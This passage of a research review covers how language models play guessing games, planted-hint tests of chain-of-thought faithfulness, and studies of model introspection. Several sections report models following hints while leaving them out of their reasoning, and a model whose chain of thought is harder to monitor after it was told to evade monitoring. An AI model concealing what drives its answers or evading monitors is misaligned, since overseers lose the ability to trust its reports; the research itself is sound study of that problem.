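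A guess below the students' average isn't enough to show this, however, since the winning number is also below the average. The table shows the average that each model would have had to expect for its guess to be a best response. The students averaged 36.7 when the target was two-thirds of the average and 27.1 when it was half.

| Model | Guess, two-thirds game | Average it implies | Guess, half game | Average it implies |
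|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 24.3 | 12.7 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 33.0 | 20.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 33.4 | 19.6 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 18.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

In the two-thirds game, all five models guessed as if people reasoned further than they do. Llama was furthest off, and the two GPT models were fairly close. In the half game, however, the GPT models guessed as if people reasoned less far than they do.

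These guesses are harder to interpret because the instructions told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model might have been trying to guess like a student, whereas a player who wanted to win would try to guess better than one. The wording also affected the choices. When Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote the instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average in the two-thirds game rose from 22.2 to 33.5, which corresponds to about one step of reasoning from 50 instead of two.

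The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the models' explanations by how many steps they described. Claude Sonnet 4 described more than one step, but not an endless chain, in 688 of its 800 explanations, compared with 373 of 800 for GPT-4o mini. Almost half of GPT-4o mini's explanations described a single step. The researchers didn't report whether the steps in each explanation matched the number that came with it.

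One explanation they quote shows why this matters. GPT-4o mini starts from 50, calculates 33, considers that others may do the same, and names 22, which looks like two steps of reasoning. But it justifies 22 as a reasonable estimate of the others' average, and the right answer to an average of 22 is about 15. A reader who looked only at the numbers could easily miss this mistake.

### Remembered answers to famous games

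A model may also name 22 because its training data included discussion of the game. Decades of published research describe the two-thirds game and its usual results, so the training data probably covers both. Zhang and Sarkar changed the numbers in the 11–20 game partly for this reason. They cite Nie and colleagues, who found that models did much worse when randomly generated payoff tables replaced famous games. They also cite Georgousis and colleagues, who found that models kept playing the standard strategy after the researchers changed the payoffs and moved the equilibrium.

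Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that models retrieve a fixed level for each type of game. He tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models. In the two-thirds game, each size mostly named one or two numbers, and the largest named 44.44 at every randomness setting. This is exactly two steps of reasoning from a starting guess of 100, but less than one step from 50.

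Teo's evidence that the level stays fixed comes from another game, in which four players decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays each player 0.4 tokens, so a player earns most by contributing nothing. Over ten rounds, people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose. The models almost never contributed less in the last round, even when told in the instructions that it was the last.

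This is consistent with a fixed level of reasoning, but models that training had made cooperative might behave the same way. Teo also notes that larger models in another study did stop cooperating in the last round, so his results may not apply to them.

The two-player version of the guessing game gives another reason to suspect that models use familiar answers without working out the game. With two players, the lower number always wins, so a player who names 0 can't lose. None of the 500 explanations that Alekseenko and colleagues collected for this version included this reasoning. Llama's average guess was 0.9 against people at academic conferences on decision-making but 18.7 against first-year students, although 0 is equally safe against both.

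## Language models that leave out what swayed their answer

A model's chain of thought can be fully consistent with its answer and still leave out what led the model to it. Researchers test for this by planting a hint in a question, which gives them one known possible influence to look for in the chain of thought.

### How the planted-hint test works

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, she assumes that the hint caused the switch and checks whether the chain of thought mentions the professor.

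Suppose she does this with 100 four-option questions, and the hint always points to a wrong answer that the model didn't choose the first time. The model keeps its answer on 70 questions, switches to the hinted answer on 26 and switches to one of the other two options on 4. The chain of thought mentions the professor in 13 of the 26 switches, so the model's faithfulness rate is 50%.

Some of those switches may be unrelated to the hint, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. Each of the two unhinted options received 2 switches, so about 2 of the 26 switches to the hinted answer probably happened by chance. If neither of those mentions the professor, the rate among the other 24 is 54%.

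The problem is worse when the hint points to the right answer, as it did in some early versions of the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a check in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered 198 hard science questions twice without any hint. It got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time.

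The test also excludes the 70 questions on which the model kept its answer. According to *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models keep their correct answer in 67% to 76% of cases, and many fail to mention the hint in those cases too. Those omissions are harder to interpret because the hint may have had no effect.

### From the first tests to open models

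Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to the online essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature affected the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention it.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test of whether reasoning models acknowledge the hints that sway their answers. It used six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged these hints 25% of the time in that test, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer chain of thought isn't necessarily more complete. When training made a model rely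 on such hints more often, it still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young then tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One kind of hint only changed the order of the options and rarely had an effect. With the other five, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 29,880 attempts, or 34%. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% of the chains of thought as treating the hint as a reason for the answer.

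| What the hint claimed | Switches to the hinted answer | Share that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

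Young suggests that models tend not to disclose deferring to an expert or to their own earlier answer, but that their training encourages them to flag anything that looks like cheating. He cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained only about 7% of the variation. In both the DeepSeek and Qwen families, the newer model did better than the older one, possibly because of changes in training.

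Young also searched for keywords in the models' final answers, which are what ordinary users read. About 87.5% of the chains of thought contained words related to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. He calls this gap suppression, but a final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short, and a keyword search can't distinguish a concealed reason from a brief reply.

### What counts as acknowledging a hint

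DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the two studies. The studies also used different criteria for acknowledgment, and the choice of criteria greatly affects the score.

A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), compared ways of judging the same 10,276 chains of thought. One method searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and counted any match as an acknowledgment of the hint. If it found none, three language models voted on whether the text relied on the hint. This method gave an overall faithfulness rate of 82.6%, compared with 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case.

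| Model | Phrase search, then a vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 80.2% | 56.9% |
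| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

(Young also reports 74.4% for the phrase search alone. But his figures for each type of hint imply about 82%, so some of the phrase-search results must be wrong. The figures for the other two methods add up.)

The methods disagreed most about the professor's hint. The phrase search and vote found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of those cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 53.9%. The first method counted 883 cases that Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and missed only two that Claude Sonnet 4 counted. In a typical disagreement, the model writes that the professor suggested B, then says that it has analysed the problem and also arrives at B. It mentions the hint but denies relying on it. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's detergent experiment did something similar when they remembered the word pairs but said they had named Tide for another reason.

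Either standard can be reasonable. A mention of the hint is enough for someone who only wants a warning that it was present, but someone who wants to know why the model chose B needs the stricter standard, because a model that gave a different answer without the hint probably didn't reach B independently.

The method also affects Young's conclusion about which hints models hide. By the looser standard, models acknowledged the professor hint more often than any other. They acknowledged the hint about an earlier conversation fairly rarely by both standards.

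For DeepSeek-R1, the two methods give 94.8% and 74.8% for the same chains of thought, a difference of 20 percentage points due to the method alone. Comparing either figure with the earlier paper's 39% therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the model. Using one method for every model helps, but the ranking may still depend on the method chosen. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. These results contradict Young's claim in *Lie to Me* that the rankings are stable. He had no human judgements to compare the methods with.

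### Incomplete but informative

METR argues that a chain of thought can be useful without being a full account of a model's reasoning, and compares it to a scratchpad. A model can take in a simple hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything down, so the hint may never appear in the chain of thought. If the model has to do several calculations to decode a hint, it will probably need to write some of them out.

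To test this, METR gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue to each answer. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues stated the answer and others hid it behind a calculation. METR examined 21,272 attempts with clues that the models couldn't decode without a chain of thought. It found only three in which the text plausibly left out both the clue and the steps.

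That standard is generous. Suppose the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2, and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. METR counts this as faithful in a relaxed sense because the steps are visible, even though the model's account of where they came from is false. When METR counted responses as faithful only if they acknowledged the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even with difficult clues. The relaxed standard is still more relevant for measuring stated depth, since a researcher can count the steps without knowing what prompted them.

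METR also gave OpenAI's o3 each problem and chain of thought, but not the clue, and had it decide whether the model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did about as well with the simplest clues. False alarms could still be a problem if clue use were rare. If 100 of 10,000 answers relied on a clue, o3 would correctly flag about 99 of them but also flag about 376 that didn't, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

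The test was also easier than real monitoring. METR's instructions pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more. The attempts with clues were on problems the model couldn't solve, while the others were on problems it sometimes could, so o3 may have picked up on that difference. METR says it didn't design the experiments to show how far people can rely on chains of thought in practice.

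More recent models show a similar pattern. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated an experiment by Emmons and colleagues on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Simple hints stated a wrong answer, while complex hints gave a rule for calculating it. Of the 11 models, GPT-5.5 most often followed simple hints without disclosing it, at 38 percentage points above the rate at which it chose the same answers without a hint. With complex hints, its figure fell to 5 points, and most models' figures were close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always disclosed it.

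Each model answered only 60 questions in the main comparison, and the researchers can't tell whether models ignored complex hints because they couldn't decode them or because they were less willing to use a hint once they had to spell it out. A finding that one model can't hide a certain kind of reasoning may also not apply to another, because models differ in what they need to write down. On hints that required multiplying large numbers, writing out the reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12.

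### When the text is necessary but the influence isn't in it

A model may need its chain of thought to solve a problem without needing to write down the influence a researcher is looking for. For example, a model diagnosing a patient might have to convert laboratory values in writing, but let the patient's age change the diagnosis without mentioning it. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested for this with open models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

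They looked at cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without a chain of thought. It therefore couldn't have settled on the answer first and written a justification afterwards. They then compared how often the model was right when the prompt included a fact about the patient ($p_1$) and when it didn't ($p_0$). Of the right answers given with the fact, the share that it influenced is at least

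$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

If a model is right 50% of the time when given a fact and 40% of the time without it, the fact influenced at least 20% of the right answers it gave with the fact. In a difficult diagnosis task, this minimum was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a clinical detail, but the chains of thought almost never included a statement that either had mattered.

This method can't identify which individual answers the fact influenced. It also assumes that a fact with such a large effect is important enough to mention. Still, the result shows that METR's reassuring finding doesn't extend to every task that requires written reasoning. METR's difficult clues were themselves hard to decode, so the models had to work through them in writing. Bürger and colleagues expect influences to show up reliably only if they take many consecutive steps to process.

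When models or people explain their guesses in a guessing game, they are more likely to include their calculations than what made them start at 50. In Alekseenko and colleagues' test, synonyms changed GPT-4o mini's guesses, but few readers would expect its explanations to mention them.

### The newest systems

Models often ignore planted hints, which leaves researchers with few cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of METR's hints more than 85% of the time until METR changed the instructions, and Anthropic had similar trouble when it tested Claude Opus 4.

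Training affects both how often a model follows hints and whether it mentions them. Dhoot and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo-3. The version trained on example responses followed hints most often but was the most open about doing so. Further training on preferred and rejected responses made the model follow fewer hints but conceal more of those it did follow. *CRoS* (2026) describes a training method that can make a model more open, and gives examples in which the trained model names a hint that another model follows without mentioning it. A model could also learn to mention every hint it sees, which would raise its score without making its reports any more grounded in what swayed its answer.

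OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is less useful for detecting misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI bases this largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall. But according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, an online commentary that quotes OpenAI's more detailed report, OpenAI's standard monitoring tests also show a decline. These tests measure something broader than whether a model mentions a hint, so the results aren't comparable with the rates above.

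Future designs could make the problem worse. According to Fortune (2026), Astra's reported architecture alarmed several safety experts, who mainly feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

### An omitted influence and a step never taken

A model's chain of thought is incomplete if it leaves out a hint that affected the answer, but not if it doesn't mention a step of reasoning that the model never took.

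Suppose a model playing the two-thirds game names 33. A researcher then adds that a game theorist recommends 22, and the model switches to 22. It explains that the other players will start at 50 and name 33, but doesn't mention the game theorist. The hint test would detect this omission.

But the model's original answer may have had a flaw that the test can't catch. It wrote that the average would be 50 and that two-thirds of 50 is 33, and it never considered that the other players might do the same calculation. That text could fully describe how it reached 33. Comparing stated and played depth wouldn't reveal the missing step either, since both depths equal one.

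Other tests of faithfulness have the same limit. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, describe tests of whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it wrote and whether the steps in that reasoning support one another. Both examine only the steps that are present. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) comes closer by requiring a chain of thought to capture all the information in the prompt that is relevant to the answer. But it addresses information that affects the answer without appearing in the text, and a step the model never performed has no such effect.

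A researcher could test whether a model missed a step by supplying that step and seeing whether the choice changes, as Alaoui and Penta did with their tutorial. She might remind the model that the other players can also multiply 50 by two-thirds. If it still names 33, it may have already considered this and concluded that the others wouldn't take that step. If it switches to 22, it may have missed the step, or it may simply have followed the reminder as a hint. She could check by giving other copies of the model an equally confident reminder that leads to a wrong number. If they follow that one just as often, the switch to 22 is weak evidence that the model had missed the step.

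## Language models trained on a decision rule and asked to describe it

Researchers who ask people how they make decisions have to estimate how they actually decide from a limited number of choices, so an apparent mistake in someone's description may be an error in the estimate. With a language model, researchers can choose a decision rule, train the model to follow it and ask the model to describe it. A planted hint also gives them a known influence to look for, but a trained rule has several parts, each with an exact size. Researchers can also save copies of the model during training and examine which parts of the model produce each answer.

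### A character with random tastes

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, designed such a task, and Atkinson and colleagues adapted it. The model makes choices for 100 characters, each of whom always chooses between two things of the same kind. One character is Gregor Samsa, who buys washing machines. The machines differ in five attributes, such as noise and price, and the researchers give each attribute a random weight from −100 to 100. Gregor's score for a machine is

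$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \cdot \frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$, $x_i$ is the machine's value on it, and $\min_i$ and $\max_i$ are the ends of its range. He picks the machine with the higher score.

Suppose Gregor's weight is 100 for noise and −40 for price, and two machines differ only in these attributes. The first is 75% of the way up the range for noise and 20% of the way up the range for price, so the two attributes add 75 − 8 = 67 to its score. The second is at 25% and 10%, which adds 25 − 4 = 21. Gregor buys the first machine even though it is louder and more expensive, which few real shoppers would do.

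The training examples include pairs of machines and Gregor's choices, but never the weights he gives to each attribute. Atkinson and colleagues then give the model 16 new choices and use regression to infer the weights behind its answers. In separate conversations, they ask the model how heavily it weighted each attribute and average 24 reports.

The researchers measure the accuracy of a model's report, which they call "faithfulness", by the correlation between the reported and inferred weights. A score of 1 means the two sets of weights rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The overall scale of the weights doesn't affect the score, so a model that reported half of each inferred weight would still score 1. A second correlation, between the inferred weights and the ones the researchers chose, measures how well the model learned the rule.

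### Accurate choices before accurate reports

Atkinson and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. They compared two saved versions of the largest, which has 32 billion parameters.

| Saved version | How well it learned the rule | Report accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier checkpoint, the model followed the rule well but described it poorly. By the later one it described the rule well too, although nobody had trained it to do so. (In the same way, people who can repeat their own earlier guesses may have a rule that they can't describe.)

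All five models, whatever their size, eventually scored about 0.9 for learning the rule, but only the largest showed signs of learning to describe it. Before this training, all but the smallest had given somewhat accurate reports, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. After it, the reports from the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had negative scores, which means these models tended to report higher weights for attributes that they actually weighted less. Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain the negative scores.

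A score of 0.83 is possible but may not be typical. The researchers tried 15 training set-ups and picked the one with the best average of the two scores partway through training, so they selected it partly for accurate reports. The delay may not be general either. In Gemma 4, another family of models, report accuracy either rose as the choices improved or stayed low. The Qwen model's early reports were also much more accurate when it could reason in writing before answering, though the researchers tried this in only one training run. Perhaps written reasoning lets the model generate a few of Gregor's choices and infer his weights from them.

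A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Atkinson and colleagues think it can describe a rule only if it stores the rule in the right layers. The later checkpoint seemed to rely on layers five or six places earlier than the first checkpoint did. They tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers and hadn't learned to describe its rule. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate. When they trained only later layers, its report accuracy was around zero or negative. The same model can therefore learn a rule in a form it can describe or in one it can't.

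### Ruling out a good guess

A model could also describe Gregor's weights accurately without any access to how it chooses. It could assume that he dislikes noise, as most people do, or it could work out the pattern from its earlier choices. Because the weights were random, assumptions about typical preferences would not help, and using separate conversations kept the model from seeing its earlier choices. Plunkett and colleagues also asked the same questions of models that had not learned the characters' choices. The table shows how closely each model's reports matched the weights the trained model used.

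| Training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| None on the characters | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The characters' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Their choices, and correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

General knowledge therefore explains very little of the models' accuracy. Practice in reporting raised that accuracy nearly to the best human result Plunkett and colleagues know of, a correlation of about 0.80 in the study by Morris and colleagues.

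The practice also helped the models report preferences that nobody had trained into them. For new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the models could again have used common sense both to choose and to report.

Even though Gregor's weights were random, learning to choose for him may have also taught the model to state those weights, without its answers drawing on its decision process. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) gives a simple example. It trained a small Qwen model to begin its answers with arbitrary words, and the model could then predict its own first word, although it had not been trained to make such predictions. It may just have learned to associate each question with a word.

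Controls like these matter because a model's reports can easily follow what the situation suggests. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four leading models an impossible task and had them rate their strain from 1 to 7 at each step. The ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after the models used a tool described as restoring their equilibrium, though it didn't change the task. A tool with a neutral description had less effect. Szeider points out that the soothing description might have changed some internal state, which the models then reported correctly. The experiment can't rule this out because the correct ratings, unlike Gregor's weights, are unknown.

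### Whether the choice and the report share a cause

Atkinson and colleagues also tested whether accurate reports are grounded. They froze the early and late checkpoints and trained a small add-on for each on the same choices by one new character. They repeated this with other characters and kept 32 pairs of add-ons. Every add-on followed its rule well, but reports scored above 0.9 with the late checkpoint and below 0.3 with the early one.

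For each add-on, the researchers then estimated how much each part contributed to the choices and, separately, to the reports. The similarity between these two patterns, where 1 means they have the same shape, averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. In both groups, the reports relied most on layer 38 of 64. The choices also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the others.

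The researchers call the test blinded because it doesn't require anyone to understand the reports. They also checked it by switching off all but the parts of an add-on that mattered most for one task, then measuring how well those parts reproduced the add-on's effect on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to reproduce the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that their choices and reports depended on much of the same machinery.

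The test is less useful for judging a single model because the two groups' scores overlap. An accurate reporter with a low score might be describing its rule in an ungrounded way, like the player who works backwards from 22 to the steps she must have taken. The accurate reporters also all came from the late checkpoint and the inaccurate ones all from the early checkpoint, so other differences between the checkpoints might explain part of the result. Atkinson and colleagues found only a weak correlation between similarity and report accuracy among 100 characters within the early checkpoint (0.20, confidence interval 0.01 to 0.38).

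### Stricter standards for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in a strong sense must meet two conditions. The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, and the model must represent something about those states as well as use them. For example, a model uses its internal states to classify a film review as positive, but this alone does not count as introspection.

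Singh and colleagues found that some apparent successes don't meet the first condition. In one earlier test, a model has to predict how strongly it holds a belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contains evidence for Rome. Llama 3 70B picked the right answer from three options 46% of the time, while a simple classifier that received only representations of the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time. In another test, models predicted labels derived from their own internal activity, but the labels were closely related to the meaning of the text. When Singh and colleagues removed that relationship, the models did little better than they would have by always giving the most common label.

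Lindsey's experiments meet the first condition because the text is the same whether or not the researcher inserts a concept into the model's activity. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but didn't insert one. Open models that had passed the original kind of test often described these trials as insertions. Even when "the text was manipulated" was offered as a third answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish manipulated text from an insertion. A model that reports an insertion may therefore be detecting only that something is unusual, and not the insertion itself. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

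Gregor's weights probably meet the first condition, because they are random and don't appear in the question. But Atkinson and colleagues' test doesn't address the second condition. A shared cause is enough for grounding, but the model could use the same stored weights for both tasks without representing them as facts about itself. Singh and colleagues also note that the reports in Plunkett and colleagues' study may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from watching a decision as it happens.

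Song, Lederman and colleagues propose another standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. The model's report of Gregor's rule might fail this standard, since the researchers who trained the model recovered its weights from 16 choices.

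### Information that does not reach the answer

A model may also have information about its own processing that it doesn't report. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity directly. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, disturbed its processing of one, and asked it to identify that sentence.

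Early in training, the probe identified the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model did so 11.1% of the time, which is exactly chance. In the finished base model, the probe's accuracy was 99.1% and the model's was 89.6%. The probe had an advantage because it learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model got none. Still, the probe could detect the information long before the model could report it.

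The availability of this information is only weak evidence of the model's abilities, though, because a probe could find the disturbed sentence 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random parameters. The model's own accuracy also depended on where the disturbance occurred. At the same strength, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues disturbed layer 6 instead of layer 0.

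Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, got a more negative result with eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters. None did better than chance when asked whether their processing had been altered. But probes detected the changes with 95.8% and 75% accuracy in the two models where he calibrated the strength of the change. A model he trained to make such reports correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials. Rubin and colleagues used a larger model and asked it to locate a change, which may explain why theirs succeeded without such training.

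One of Ferrara's models always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it was less confident in that answer after a real change. Its confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.647, where 0.5 is chance. So a model may lack information about itself, or it may have the information and fail to report it. Extra training can help with the second problem, as it did for Ferrara's model and for GPT-4o.

### When behaviour changes after the training

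Training a model to explain itself creates a new difficulty, because the training can change the behaviour that the explanations describe. A model might learn to explain its old self. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this mainly with Qwen3-8B and multiple-choice questions that included a hint. They recorded the model's answers with and without the hint, then trained it to say how its answer would change if the hint were removed. The training minimised

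$$\text{error on the old explanations} + \lambda \cdot \text{drift from the old behaviour},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ holds the model's answers closer to the original ones.

Some answers changed anyway. For example, a model that had answered A with the hint and B without it might now answer B both times. The explanation it learned, that removing the hint changes its answer from A to B, would then be wrong, because removing the hint no longer changes the answer. When the old and new explanations differed, the model favoured the new one 79% of the time, although its training had included only explanations of its old behaviour. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of stories from Reddit and 63% for whether the model would refuse a request.

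This worked only when the training also limited the drift in behaviour. Without that limit, the model's explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its current behaviour. Guo and colleagues also found signs of grounding when they copied internal activity from one question to another. Copies that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the limit.

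To check whether the new behaviour was just easier to explain, the researchers trained a second copy of the original model on the first model's new behaviour and explanations. This copy explained the first model's behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the first model itself.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the explanations used in training must mostly fit the model's current behaviour. The effect disappeared once they had replaced about 40% of the explanations with random wrong ones. But it survived when they trained Qwen on explanations of a Llama model's behaviour, which matched Qwen's only 53% of the time. The type of mismatch evidently matters as well as the amount, and the researchers say their account is incomplete.

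The model's explanations also matched behaviour it had learned from other data. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions during the same training, without any explanations for them. It then correctly predicted, 90.5% of the time, how removing a hint would change its answer to these questions. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) had reported a simpler version of this result, in which models predicted their own updated behaviour after researchers changed it. But Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue, so a model that can explain the effect of a hint may not be able to explain anything else.

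### Reports of strategic depth

None of these tests has a model report how many steps of reasoning about others it took. Gregor's weights stay the same in every choice, so a model can learn them from many examples and store them. The number of steps can change from one game to the next, so an accurate report would have to describe the reasoning behind one particular choice. Guo and colleagues do ask about particular answers, but their question is what would happen if a cue were removed, and a step the model never took can't be removed.

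*Looking Inward* comes closest to testing strategic reasoning. Models that had learned to predict their own behaviour were no better at coordinating with copies of themselves. They also struggled to predict their behaviour in tasks that required long outputs, such as writing a story, so they might also have trouble predicting where a long chain of strategic reasoning would end.

Researchers could adapt the task by giving each character a random depth instead of random weights. Gregor might always take two steps of reasoning and Prometheus four, in a game like Ring 11–20 where each depth leads to a different choice. After training the model on these choices, researchers would ask it in a separate conversation how many steps each character takes. The payoffs would have to vary, or the model could memorise that Gregor names 14 without doing any reasoning. Even then, the model might answer "two"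 correctly only because it had learned that label for Gregor. To rule that out, researchers would need to find the parts of the model that work out 17 and then 14, and check whether altering them also changes the number of steps the model reports.
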